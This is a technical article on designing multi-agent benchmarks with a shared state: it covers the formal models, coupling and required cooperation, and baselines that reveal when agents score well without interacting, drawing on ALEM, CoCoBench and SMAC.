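# Designing multi-agent benchmarks with a shared state: how to test interaction and not individual skill

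## What a shared-state benchmark measures

A multi-agent benchmark is a standard test that gives several AI agents a task in one environment and scores the group, usually with a single number such as a win rate or the share of tasks finished. In a shared-state benchmark, all the agents act on one set of facts about the environment, called the shared state, such as where the objects are, who holds which tool and how much of the budget is left. Any agent can change these facts, and what each agent can do later depends on them. Warehouse robots on one floor share a state in this way, as do coding agents that edit one repository.

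The single team score is hard to interpret because it combines the effects of individual skill, interaction and team organisation. Each member may be good at its own part, where individual skill means what an agent can achieve without taking account of what the others do. The members may also take account of one another, or whoever set up the team may have organised it sensibly, with a turn order, a leader or a channel for messages.

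Teams that do about equally well on ordinary tasks can differ widely in how well they coordinate. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, put teams of language-model agents into a survival game called ALEM, where part of the reward comes from ordinary tasks and part from tasks built around joint action. On the hardest setting, a team of GPT-5.4 agents earned 11.8 per cent of the available ordinary reward and a team of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents earned 13.8 per cent, with overlapping confidence intervals. On the coordination tasks, they earned 4.2 and 17.5 per cent respectively. Someone who saw only the totals, 8.6 and 15.4 per cent, would probably conclude that Gemini was better at both kinds of task. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), which covers nine coordination problems, also reports that greater capability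 or more reasoning effort does not reliably improve coordination.

How agents are organised can matter just as much. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses the Dining Philosophers, an old computer science exercise. Agents sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up one fork and keeps it, nobody can eat, and the group is in deadlock. Five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90 per cent of 30 episodes when they had to act at the same time without talking. With the same model and forks, but three rounds of messages before each move, they deadlocked in none of 20 episodes.

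To attribute a difference to one ingredient, a benchmark has to hold the others fixed. A comparison of two models needs the same environment and organisation. A comparison of two organisations needs the same environment and model, as well as other controls, because a scheme with more messages also tends to give the agents more information and computation. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing evaluations for comparing architectures with different prompts, tools or computational budgets, which makes it impossible to separate the effects of the architecture from those of the implementation.

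Chance also affects benchmark scores. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) began by comparing two coordination channels with a baseline that had none, on simulated retail-service tasks. It found no detectable effect, but only 8 to 17 informative pairs of runs came from tasks where the channels were active, too few to conclude much.

### The formal setting

The usual mathematical model for such environments comes from planning theory, and Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, give it in a compact form. Its parts are these:

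- a set of agents, numbered 1 to *n*;
- a set *S* of states, with a starting state *s*₀. A state describes everything about the environment that bears on what happens next;
- for each agent *i*, a set of actions *A*ᵢ. One action from every agent makes a joint action, *a* = (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ);
- a transition function *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that joint action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. These are the dynamics;
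- for each agent, a set of local observations, with a rule for how likely each one is. Agent *i* sees its own observation *o*ᵢ and may not see *s* itself;
- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*), the number that the group earns at a step;
- a horizon *H*, the number of steps.

A local policy maps an agent's observation history to an action. A joint policy is one local policy for each agent, and its value is the expected total reward over the *H* steps.

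Both *T* and *R* take the joint action as input, so they can represent interaction between agents, but the definition doesn't require any. The transition function can split into *n* separate pieces, one for each agent, with a reward that adds up their results. The agents then have no effect on one another, like *n* people playing solitaire in the same room.

When every agent receives the same reward, the model is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the actions, and "partially observable" means that agents may see only part of the state.) When each agent has its own reward function *R*ᵢ, the model is a partially observable stochastic game, or POSG. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004) define POSGs in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, with shared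 rewards as a special case. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the difference in a simulator can be one line of code, which returns either the same reward to every agent or different rewards.

What a score can mean depends on whether the agents share a reward. If they do, there is a best joint policy, and the score measures how far the team falls short of it. If each agent has its own reward, there is generally no joint policy that is best for everyone. There are only equilibria, which are joint policies from which no agent gains by changing its own behaviour alone. An evaluator who reports one number for the group has therefore decided how to weigh one agent's gain against another's. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) note in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* that results in games with conflicting interests also depend on which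 opponents the evaluator picks.

Coordination can still be hard when agents share a reward. Every best joint policy is an equilibrium, but many equilibria are bad. In Garrido-Merchán's example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. If both choose 1, the team earns *K*; if both choose 0, it earns nothing; and if they differ, it loses *P*. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium however large *K* is, because the team loses *P* if one agent switches alone. The agents can get stuck there even though they have the same interests and each is able to choose 1.

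The best plan also depends on the sizes of the rewards. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, a victim is behind one of two doors, and each of two rescuers gets a private signal that is right 80 per cent of the time. The pair scores 10 if both enter the correct door, loses 10 if both enter the wrong one, and loses a set penalty if they split up. With a penalty of 2, the best plan is for each rescuer to follow its signal, which scores 5.36 on average. With a penalty of 20, the best plan is for both to ignore their signals and always take the same door, which scores 0 on average. So agents that ignore their signals may be playing correctly, and one has to know the penalty to interpret their behaviour.

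Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved that finding the best joint policy for a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, even with two agents. This rules out a polynomial-time method for the general problem, although one exists for a single agent that sees the full state. A single agent can summarize its history as a belief about the state, but when there are two, each must also predict what the other will do, which depends on a history it has not seen. Outside small environments, a designer therefore often cannot compute the highest possible score and needs a substitute. *CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of household robot tasks, keeps only the tasks that a reference policy with privileged information can solve.

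### The protocol as a separate object

The model so far leaves out the coordination protocol, or protocol for short, which is the set of rules for who acts when, who sees what, who says what to whom, who has authority and how the group settles conflicts. For example, the protocol determines whether one agent may watch another choose before choosing itself. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Hierarchy Help?*, give the protocol its own symbol, Γ, alongside the states, observations, actions and transition law. Kim and colleagues split it into a communication topology (who can reach whom) and an orchestration policy, and list both separately from the agents and the environment.

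At each step of an episode, the environment produces a local observation *o*ᵢ for each agent. The protocol selects which agents to call on and may give them more information, such as messages from teammates, a leader's instruction, or the news that a neighbour has already moved. Each selected agent chooses an action based on its observation and any information from the protocol. The protocol combines these choices into a joint action *a*, and the environment applies *T* to it.

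The expected score is therefore a function of three things, *J*(*E*, π, Γ), where *E* is the environment, π the agents and Γ the protocol. For language-model agents π covers the model and its harness, the software that builds the prompts, carries the messages and executes the actions. The effect of replacing one protocol with another is

*J*(*E*, π, Γ₂) − *J*(*E*, π, Γ₁),

with *E* and π the same in both terms. A comparison of models changes π and keeps Γ, and its result holds for that Γ. Under another protocol the order of the models might be different. *Silo-Bench* (2026) has a design of this kind, with team size (from 2 to 100 agents), protocol (direct messages, broadcast or a shared file system) and model as three separate factors.

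Separating *E*, π and Γ takes some judgement. Hasan and BusiReddyGari count three protocol variables: the rounds of messages, the prompt and the size of the group. The rounds clearly belong to the protocol, and so does a prompt that tells even-numbered philosophers to reach right first and odd-numbered ones to reach left, since it fixes in advance who yields in a conflict. A prompt that asks each agent to reason about what the others will do is harder to classify, and one could equally count it as part of π.

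Group size seems to belong in a different category because changing it also changes *E*. Ten philosophers have ten forks, so the set of states is different. When Hasan and BusiReddyGari doubled the number of philosophers, deadlock fell from 90 to 10 per cent, but it also fell for agents that picked their moves at random. Some of the improvement, perhaps a lot of it, must therefore come from the fact that a larger table deadlocks less easily.

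### A bridge and two carriers

A very small environment illustrates the distinction. Two carriers, A and B, each have two steps to cross a one-lane bridge. At each step, each carrier chooses Go or Wait. If neither has crossed yet and both choose Go, neither crosses. Otherwise, a carrier that chooses Go crosses. A carrier that has crossed stays across, and its later choices have no effect. Before each step, both carriers can see who has crossed. They share one score, the number of carriers across after the second step, so this is a Dec-POMDP.

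The table gives the next state for each state and joint action, with A's choice listed first. The last column gives the score if the episode ends in that row's state.

| State | Go, Go | Go, Wait | Wait, Go | Wait, Wait | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither across | Neither across | A across | B across | Neither across | 0 |
| A across | Both across | A across | Both across | A across | 1 |
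| B across | Both across | Both across | B across | B across | 1 |
| Both across | Both across | Both across | Both across | Both across | 2 |

That is the whole environment. The protocol sets whether the carriers choose at the same moment or in turn, and whether they may talk first. The bridge resembles a published test problem from Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, in which two nodes share a broadcast channel and their messages collide if both send at once.

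### From team games to language-model teams

The early tests came from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from a reward. In keepaway soccer, from 2005, a team had to keep possession of a ball, and several gridworlds followed. In 2019 Samvelyan and colleagues objected that researchers often proposed one-off environments and that most agents in the soccer tasks had little coordinating to do. They offered a set of StarCraft II battles, scored by win rate, as a common standard. Researchers also adopted Overcooked, a game of short-range handovers, and Hanabi, a cooperative card game. They often took high returns on such games as evidence that agents had learned to coordinate under uncertainty. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) audited 37 scenarios and found that agents without memory did as well as agents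 with memory in over half of them. This result bears more directly on memory than on interaction, but it shows that a high return is not enough to infer that agents have the skill the designers meant to test.

Agents built on language models no longer needed training on the task, so a researcher could run the same model under any protocol, but for some time few benchmarks did. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) scores teams in six scenarios, from writing research proposals to building in Minecraft, on the task itself and on coordination, which a language model judges. Its main comparison of models uses one protocol, a mesh in which agents talk to each other directly, though it also tests star, chain and tree arrangements. *ProtocolBench* (2025) describes earlier benchmarks as tied to fixed communication mechanisms, and Hasan and BusiReddyGari likewise write that the literature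 mostly measures whether agents succeed under a given protocol. Chen and colleagues add that an overall success rate can hide duplicated work, conflicts over a tool and handoffs that go wrong.

This history raises two questions. The first is whether the environment requires interaction. If agents that ignore one another can score well, a high score is not evidence of coordination, whatever the protocol. This question concerns *T* and *R*, and a designer can begin on it before running any models. The second is whether the comparison isolates the protocol. Even when the environment requires interaction at every step, the better arm of an experiment (one of the conditions compared, such as one protocol) may also have had easier instances, longer prompts or luckier runs. This question therefore concerns everything that differs between the two terms of the subtraction.

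## Making each agent's success depend on the others

An environment requires interaction only if what one agent does makes a difference to another. Chen and colleagues give a condition for this that a designer can check before running any model. They write *F*(*u*, *s*) for the feasibility of a skill *u* in state *s*, its contribution to the goal or its cost. A skill is a high-level action, such as putting an apple in a cabinet, and Δ(*s*, *u*) is the state that results from carrying out *u* in *s*. A task is coupled if there are two agents *i* and *j*, with skills *u*ᵢ and *u*ⱼ, for which

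*F*(*u*ᵢ, *s*) ≠ *F*(*u*ᵢ, Δ(*s*, *u*ⱼ)).

The task is coupled if robot *j* can close the cabinet while robot *i* is still holding the apple, because closing it stops *i* from putting the apple in.

Read literally, the formula treats the two carriers on the bridge as uncoupled, even though they interfere with each other when both move in the same step. If A has not crossed and B stands still, A's Go adds 1 to the score whether or not B has already crossed, so the two sides of the formula are equal. They are also equal for every other state and action on the bridge. To capture the interference, the test must compare A's options under each of B's simultaneous choices. On the last step, with neither across, Go is worth 1 more than Wait to the team if B waits, and 1 less than Wait if B goes.

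CoCoBench does not need this extension because its simulator carries out simultaneous choices one at a time, in a fixed order. If the bridge worked like that, both carriers could choose Go in the first step and cross. How a simulator resolves simultaneous actions can therefore create or remove coupling.

A more serious problem is that the condition is too weak, because it requires only that some interference exist somewhere in the environment. Suppose each carrier also has a private plank beside the bridge. The carriers can still collide on the bridge, so the task is still coupled. But both can use their planks in the first step and score the full 2 without either knowing that the other exists.

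CoCoBench also checks that the reference plan, besides solving each instance, gets close to the top coordination score, and that the right objects are in reachable places. These checks establish that a well-coordinated plan exists, but they don't rule out an uncoordinated plan that does just as well.

### Agents that cannot affect one another

Two older ideas from planning theory are stricter. The first describes environments in which agents leave one another's states alone. Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues (2004), in *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*, split the state into one part for each agent, plus external features such as the weather or the time, which no agent can change. The process is transition independent if each agent's part changes only according to its own previous value, the agent's own action and the external features. Without the external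 features, as in *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012), the transition function is a plain product:

*T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = *P*₁(*s*₁′ | *s*₁, *a*₁) × … × *P*ₙ(*s*ₙ′ | *s*ₙ, *a*ₙ).

Becker and colleagues' main example is a pair of Mars rovers that explore adjacent areas. A rover's part of the state is its location, the data it has collected and the time left in the day. Some sites lie on the border, and both rovers can work there at once without getting in each other's way. Neither can detect anything the other does, so if one could leave a marker on a rock, the marker must be invisible to the other.

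The rovers do share a score. Two experiments at the same border site produce redundant data, so together they are worth less than twice as much as one. Two photographs of the same area can be worth more together than separately, because they help to build a 3D model. The rovers therefore meet CoCoBench's condition (the second experiment contributes less once the first is done), even though neither rover can change anything in the other's world. They have to settle any plan for avoiding duplicate work before the mission starts.

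The last remaining dependence between agents disappears if the group does best whenever each agent maximises its own reward. If each agent also sees its own part of the state in full, the problem splits into *n* separate single-agent problems, which are solvable in polynomial time.

A shared-state benchmark should therefore avoid transition independence. The bridge does, since whether A gets across can depend on B's choice. Unfortunately, so does the version with planks, because one possible collision is enough to stop the joint transition probability from being a product of the individual ones. *Scalable Planning in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2021) offers a graded version, in which a number δ bounds how much the other agents can affect any one agent's transition probabilities. This helps when influence is weak everywhere, but δ is a bound over all states, so it will be large if agents can block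 each other in one corner of the map, even if no sensible team ever goes there.

### Tasks that no single agent can solve

The second idea is required cooperation, which Zhang and Kambhampati (2014) define in *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*. They call a problem *k*-agent solvable if some *k* of the available agents can reach the goal without the others. A problem has required cooperation if it is solvable, but not by any single agent, so every plan that works involves at least two agents.

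Zhang and Kambhampati prove that checking whether a task requires cooperation is PSPACE-complete in general, which means it is as hard as any problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Their proof takes any planning problem for one agent and adds a helper with a single action. That action reaches the goal directly, but only after the first agent takes an easy step. The two agents can therefore always succeed together, and cooperation is required exactly when the first agent could not succeed alone. Checking that means determining whether the original problem has a solution.

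A designer can still deliberately create problems that require cooperation, because Zhang and Kambhampati also identify what makes it necessary. The most common cause is that the agents differ. A truck cannot fly, so a package for a non-airport address in another city needs a truck and a plane. If no rover carries both a camera and a rock-analysis instrument, a mission that requires both instruments needs two rovers. To test whether such differences are the only cause, they imagine a "super agent" with all the abilities of the team. If it could solve the problem alone, cooperation was necessary only because of how the abilities were divided. Most problems in the standard planning-competition domains are of this kind.

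When the agents are identical, a task can require more than one of them for two other reasons. The first is a move that cannot be undone. For example, two packages start at the same place but have different destinations, and the roads are one-way, so a truck that has delivered one package cannot come back for the other. The second is a loop among the conditions for acting. In the paper's example, two thieves want to move a diamond to the next room. Taking it locks the door, and the switch that unlocks the door is outside. A thief working alone would be locked in with the diamond, but two can succeed if one waits by the switch.

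If the agents are identical and neither cause is present, any one of them can reach the goal alone. The theorem assumes that actions are instantaneous and happen one at a time, with no deadline. It is still a useful warning that adding more identical robots to an ordinary household chore will not make them need one another.

Required cooperation is not enough by itself. The one-way example needs two trucks but hardly any coordination, because neither truck affects the other once each has taken a package. The bridge example meets the condition only because each carrier has to move itself. Zhang and Kambhampati exclude such cases by considering only goals about the rest of the world, not about where the agents end up.

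A more useful condition combines the two ideas and applies them to good plans. In every joint policy that scores well, at least one agent should take an action whose effect would have been different if another agent had acted differently. The original bridge meets this condition because scoring 2 requires exactly one carrier to go in the first step, and that carrier would not have crossed if the other had gone too. The bridge with planks fails because a carrier on its own plank crosses whatever the other does. However, the condition does not require agents to pay attention to each other, since the plan "A first, then B" satisfies it even if neither carrier ever looks at the other.

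There is some evidence that requiring cooperation makes scores more informative. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) used two layouts of the cooking game Overcooked. Neither player can make a soup alone in the first layout, but either can in the second, though passing onions across a counter is faster. They tested four kinds of agent that other researchers had trained to work with unfamiliar partners, and counted how often one player's action set up something the other then used towards a finished soup. With human partners, the correlation between this count and the team's reward was 0.81 where cooperation was required and 0.19 where it was optional.

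The 0.81 is partly built in, because reward and handovers must rise together when no soup is possible without a handover. A designer wants that link in a score. In the optional layout, two of the agents each earned 120 points when playing with a copy of themselves, but one made about 10 useful handovers and the other fewer than 2. Agents in that layout also failed to take up between 70 and 98 per cent of their human partners' attempts to start a handover, compared with 37 to 41 per cent in the required layout. Since there were only two layouts, other differences between the kitchens may explain some of this.

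Some language-model benchmarks now require cooperation by design. *AgentWorld* (2026) has 100 human-annotated tasks, such as crafting, trading and combat, in an online role-playing game, and describes them as impossible for any single agent. The best of four models completed 52 per cent of them. Less than a third of that model's actions contributed causally to completing a task, so even when a task requires several agents, many of their actions may not affect the result.

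### Five sources of coupling

Making a task longer or harder does not necessarily make it coupled. *MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 50 tasks from each of three benchmarks that researchers often use for agent teams. Tasks were single jobs or mainly serial in 98 per cent of the sample from GAIA (questions that need tools), 98 per cent from SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and 74 per cent from Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work). Only 22 per cent of the Terminal-Bench tasks definitely had substantial branches that depended on one another.

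MAC-Bench therefore builds its 48 tasks from graphs of subtasks linked by two kinds of relation. In a dependency, one subtask supplies something that another needs, so it must come first. In a shared-resource coupling, two subtasks change the same thing and affect each other, but the graph doesn't fix their order. However, both relations are between subtasks, and one agent can do all the subtasks. With GPT-6 Luna as the model, a single agent made 17.7 per cent progress on average, while the best of four team systems made 22.6 per cent and the other three made between 5 and 10 per cent.

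The kind of coupling in a task therefore matters, as does how easily a team can avoid it. CoCoBench has 897 instances, split roughly equally among four kinds of task.

The first and weakest kind of dependence is division of work. In one task, robots have to put a potato and a lettuce in the fridge and turn off the light. Any one robot could do all of this, and the robots depend on each other only in that one wastes a trip if a teammate has already put the potato away. Finishing the task is therefore not evidence that they divided the work well, unless the time limit is tight. Chen and colleagues note that a successful trajectory with the work done in series does not demonstrate the intended behaviour.

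In tasks where the order of steps matters, the robots put an apple and a lettuce in a cabinet and then close it. The coupling is stronger here because a robot that closes the cabinet too early makes its teammate's action impossible, not just redundant. But the coupling goes away if one robot carries both items and closes the door itself.

The third kind involves an exclusive resource, such as a single knife when several robots have food to slice. A robot that keeps the knife after using it holds up the others. This dependence also seems avoidable, because all the robots can take the same actions, so one robot could keep the knife and slice everything. Sharing even takes extra actions, since one robot has to put the knife down and another has to pick it up.

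*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes exclusive resources harder to avoid. Its 48 tasks are for teams of three to seven agents and are built from locks, message channels and counters. A lock is something only one agent can hold at a time, such as a file in a shared codebase. A counter represents capacity that agents use up, such as biological samples or slots for silicon wafers. A lock interferes with other agents only while someone holds it, but a used sample is gone for good. The task descriptions list the agents and resources but not who should take which lock first, so the team has to decide that. Small additions make this much more complicated. In the shared-codebase tasks, a model checker found 525 distinct states for the easiest version and about 2.1 million for the hardest, which has seven agents.

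CoCoBench's fourth kind of task is the handover. The robots must move a phone, a pen and a book to a desk by way of a side table. Some robots may only move items from the source to the table, and the others may only move them from the table to the desk. These are the only CoCoBench tasks that give different robots different sets of allowed actions, and the only ones that clearly prevent a robot from working alone. With the roles fixed, the team only has to coordinate its pace so that the table doesn't overflow and no robot waits at an empty table.

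Wang and colleagues' factory benchmark, DESBench, focuses on delayed effects through queues and budgets, for which CoCoBench has no separate category. Each job follows a fixed route of operations, which agents assign to groups of machines called cells. Each cell can admit only a limited number of jobs, and a full cell blocks the ones before it. The agents must also keep workload, energy, carbon and capacity within a shared budget. Sending a job to a cell may cause no trouble at the time but leave another agent with no feasible choice much later. This coupling is hard to avoid, because every job uses queue space and part of the budget. It is also hard to diagnose, because when the budget runs out, the decision responsible may have been made many events earlier, and machine breakdowns may have contributed.

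### How ALEM builds its coordination tasks

ALEM, a survival game from Tessera and colleagues, combines several kinds of coupling in one world and lets researchers adjust how demanding they are. It extends Craftax-Coop, a game in which agents explore, gather materials, trade, craft tools, build and fight across nine levels. ALEM classifies two coupled actions by the time between them, Δ*t* = |*t* − *t*′|.

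At the long-range end of the scale, one agent gathers wood for a pickaxe that another agent can use much later to mine stone. In a handover, one agent starts to mine a block or build a shelter, and a second must finish within a limited number of steps. If nobody finishes a building in time, the site reverts and the first agent gets its materials back. In a simultaneous task, Δ*t* is zero, and the required number of agents must act on the same target in the same step. Tessera and colleagues also place earlier environments on this scale. StarCraft battles, for example, mostly test near-simultaneous fire on one target.

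Simultaneous tasks come in two forms, hard and soft. A hard task gives no reward unless enough agents act together. An agent can attempt a soft task alone, but the attempt may fail and the reward is smaller, while agents that act together get a bonus. Game theorists call the soft form an assurance game, in which each agent does best by joining in if it expects the others to, and is safer acting alone if it doesn't. Making diamond tools or armour is always a hard task and requires two agents at the same forge in the same step.

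ALEM treats roles similarly. Its agents are foragers, miners and warriors, but any agent may attempt any role's special actions. Specialists always succeed, and others succeed with a probability that depends on the difficulty setting. Tessera and colleagues call this soft specialisation.

ALEM redraws these requirements in every episode. Each eligible block has a 25 per cent chance of needing coordination. If it does, the game sets whether the task is a handover or simultaneous, and how many agents it takes, from two to the whole team. A tree that one agent can fell alone in one episode may therefore need three agents in the next. Many earlier games redraw the map but keep the rules for cooperation fixed, so agents can learn one pattern of interaction and repeat it on every map.

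A single number, α, sets the difficulty of coordination. World generation is deterministic, so changing α leaves the map and the number of coordination opportunities as they were. It changes how hard the opportunities are to use:

| What α changes | Easy (α = 0.3) | Medium (α = 0.6) | Hard (α = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability setting for whole-team requirements | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Handover window, lower limit (steps) | 9 | 5 | 3 |
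| Handover window, upper limit (steps) | 17 | 10 | 6 |
| Probability that a lone attempt at a soft task fails | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Probability that a non-specialist succeeds | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The limits on the handover window are max(3, ⌈12(1 − α)⌉) and max(6, ⌈24(1 − α)⌉), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The values in the other rows are α or 1 − α. An optional switch makes monsters tougher and starting supplies smaller as α rises. With the switch off, survival itself is equally hard at every α.

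This separation is the best feature of the design. In many environments, the obvious way to make coordination harder is to add agents or enlarge the map, but that also changes each agent's individual work. In ALEM, a designer can compare two difficulty levels on the same map. Trained agents score lower as α rises, and their actions are more statistically dependent on each other in the full game than in versions without these mechanisms.

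### What each choice costs

Hard role gates are the simplest way to force cooperation. If only miners can mine and only foragers can gather food, the team needs both. But the rules then fix who does what, so the agents have no roles to allocate. A single agent with every ability could do the whole task, so the difficulty comes from splitting up the abilities and not from the task itself. CoCoBench's handovers have this limitation, which is reasonable because they are meant to isolate pacing. Hard gates are unsuitable for a benchmark meant to test role allocation.

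Soft specialisation lets agents decide whether to cooperate, but it also lets them succeed alone. Even on Hard, a non-specialist succeeds one time in ten. If it loses little by failing, it can keep trying until it succeeds, which takes ten attempts on average, and may get by without its teammates. How strongly soft roles encourage cooperation therefore depends on how much an agent loses with each failed attempt, which α does not set directly. The same applies when an agent attempts a soft task alone.

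Hard simultaneous tasks have neither problem. A super agent could not complete one alone, because the task requires a set number of agents to be present, however capable they are, and the team still has to choose a target and a time. But these tasks give no partial credit, so a team whose members agree on a target but arrive one step apart scores the same as a team whose members ignored one another. Success also requires navigation and timing, so a low score can come from poor individual skill. Handovers are more forgiving because the second agent can act at any point within a time window, but if the window is wide enough, that agent may finish the job by accident.

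Redrawing the requirements makes a memorised routine less useful, but it also makes episodes differ more, so an evaluator needs more of them for a precise average. ALEM also shows the agents how many of them a task needs, whether the task is hard or soft, and how long a handover has left to run. Without this information, agents might fail because they never discovered the rule. Providing it makes the test more about organising a joint action than about noticing that one is necessary.

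Rewards also affect whether agents help each other. In ALEM, rewards are individual by default, and a coordination bonus goes only to the agents who took part, which makes this a POSG rather than a Dec-POMDP. An agent that hands over its wood may gain nothing when a teammate later mines stone, so refusing to help can be sensible for that agent even if it lowers the team's average. A designer who wants to test the ability to coordinate separately from willingness should give all agents the same reward. Coordination tasks also account for only 159 of the 376 points available to an agent in ALEM.

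Finally, a single difficulty number is convenient, but α changes team requirements, handover windows, lone attempts and specialisation together, so if a team does worse on Hard than on Easy, the drop could come from any of them. To find out which one matters, an evaluator has to vary each setting separately while keeping the others at their Easy values.

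## Ruling out solutions that need no interaction

As the plan "A first, then B" shows, coupling in the rules doesn't guarantee interaction during play, so a designer has to check for solutions that need no interaction. Proving that none exists is usually impractical, but the designer can run teams that lack some ability that interaction would require. If these teams score about as well as a normal team, a high score is not evidence of that ability.

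It makes sense to begin with the tests that need the fewest resources, which use random agents, one agent alone, or one controller moving all the agents. Open-loop policies come next, then agents that cannot see or hear each other. Unfamiliar partners come last because they require several independently built teams.

### Random agents, a lone agent and a single controller

Agents that pick legal actions at random give the chance baseline. A benchmark passes this test if they score near the bottom of the scale, and fails if they come close to real teams. The bridge does badly. In the first step, random carriers choose differently half the time, and then exactly one crosses. The other follows in the second step with probability ½, so this branch is worth 1.5 on average. If neither crosses in the first step, there is again an even chance that one crosses in the second, which is worth 0.5. The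 expected score is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1.0.

Random play thus earns half the maximum, and a team that reports 50 per cent on the bridge has shown nothing.

One way to lower the chance baseline is to penalize wrong guesses. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark based on the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*. Two players must defuse a bomb covered in puzzles, and the game ends after three mistakes. Only the Defuser can see the bomb, and only the Expert has the manual.

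For the lone-agent test, the designer removes the other agents or makes them stand still. The one that remains should achieve little. On the bridge it crosses and scores 1, so half of the maximum needs no partner at all. GPTNT is meant to be impossible alone, since the manual's rules are arbitrary and real knowledge of bombs doesn't help. But the game dates from 2015, and a model may have learned the manual during training. Parekh and colleagues therefore also test agents with no partner and no manual. If such an agent solves puzzles more often than guessing would allow, it is probably relying on memory. (To claim that a team beats a lone agent, one would also have to give both the same amount of computation.)

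Tests of this kind need a normal team that scores well above zero, because a weakened team cannot score below zero. None of the five models in GPTNT defused a bomb in the main real-time test. Together they solved 15 puzzles, fewer than the 18 solved by the weakest of ten human pairs. In such cases the designer needs a finer measure or an easier task. When each bomb had only one puzzle and the clock stopped while the models generated text, the average success rate was 24.4 per cent, which leaves some room for a drop.

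A single controller should score high on the task, because it sees everything that any agent sees and chooses all their actions, so it has no coordination problem. If it also scores badly, the task is hard for some other reason, and low team scores are little evidence about coordination. If separate agents with no contact match the controller's score, the team has nothing to gain from interaction. This happens on the bridge, where the controller and a fixed order both score 2.

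Samvelyan and colleagues ran a similar test in their StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC). A script sent the whole team to attack the nearest enemy and then the next, ignoring the limits on what each unit could see. It did fairly badly, and they concluded that the battles required more complex behaviour. However, this ruled out only one simple strategy, and an even simpler kind worked on many of the maps.

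### Why a fixed script can be optimal

An open-loop policy is a fixed sequence of actions that depends only on the time step and the agent's name. On the bridge, A can play Go then Wait while B plays Wait then Go. One carrier crosses in each step, so the score is 1 + 1 = 2, the maximum.

More generally, if every episode starts in the same state and each joint action in a given state leads to exactly one next state, a team loses nothing by finding the best sequence of joint actions in advance and giving each agent its own part to replay. Under these conditions, the sequence of joint actions determines every state in the episode, and so the total reward. Observations can influence only which sequence the team plays. The expected score of a policy that uses them is therefore an average of the total rewards of the sequences it might play, which cannot exceed the reward of the best sequence.

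An environment can hide almost everything from each agent and still have an optimal team that ignores its observations. This result concerns only the best possible score. Finding the right sequence of actions may be very hard, and agents may well use their observations while they learn.

### What happened to SMAC

SMAC has 14 battles, in which each agent controls one unit and the game's own AI controls the enemy. Each battle always has the same units in the same starting positions. By the time *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) re-examined SMAC, other papers had cited it more than 600 times, and recent algorithms won nearly every game on most maps.

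Ellis and colleagues trained two versions each of two standard algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX. The full version received the usual observations plus the time step, while the open-loop version received only the time step and the agent's name. Both could use the complete game state during training, as is normal for these algorithms, but not during play. Ellis and colleagues trained the open-loop QMIX only on maps that the open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved.

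| Map | Agents' army | Enemy army | How the open-loop policies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | the same | MAPPO matched the full policy |
| 3s5z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same | MAPPO matched the full policy |
| 1c3s5z | 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same | MAPPO matched the full policy |
| bane_vs_bane | 20 Zerglings, 4 Banelings | the same | MAPPO matched the full policy |
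| 8m_vs_9m | 8 Marines | 9 Marines | High win rate, well below the full policy |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 Marines | 30 Marines | High win rate, well below the full policy |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 Colossi | 64 Zerglings | MAPPO learned nothing, QMIX did well |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 Marines | 6 Marines | Neither learned a good policy |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 Hydralisks | 8 Zealots | Neither learned a good policy |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | Neither learned a good policy |
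| corridor | 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings | Neither learned a good policy |

Full policies did better overall, but at least one open-loop version succeeded on every map except the last four. A win by an open-loop policy proves that the shortcut exists, but a loss doesn't rule it out, because the policy may not have found the right sequence of actions. Samvelyan and colleagues had already suspected that exploration was the obstacle on many of the hardest maps.

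A second experiment supported the same conclusion. QMIX learns to estimate how much reward the team can still expect from a joint action. Ellis and colleagues hid every feature of the battle and tried to predict the trained network's estimates. The prediction error peaked at about 15 per cent of the average estimate and stayed between 5 and 10 per cent for most of the episode. The features of the battle evidently added little information beyond the time step.

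On a map where a script wins as often as a full policy, a win is no evidence that any agent was taking account of its teammates. This holds even though the teams did concentrate their fire and kite stronger enemies (retreat so that the enemy chases them without doing much damage).

### Random starts and information worth sharing

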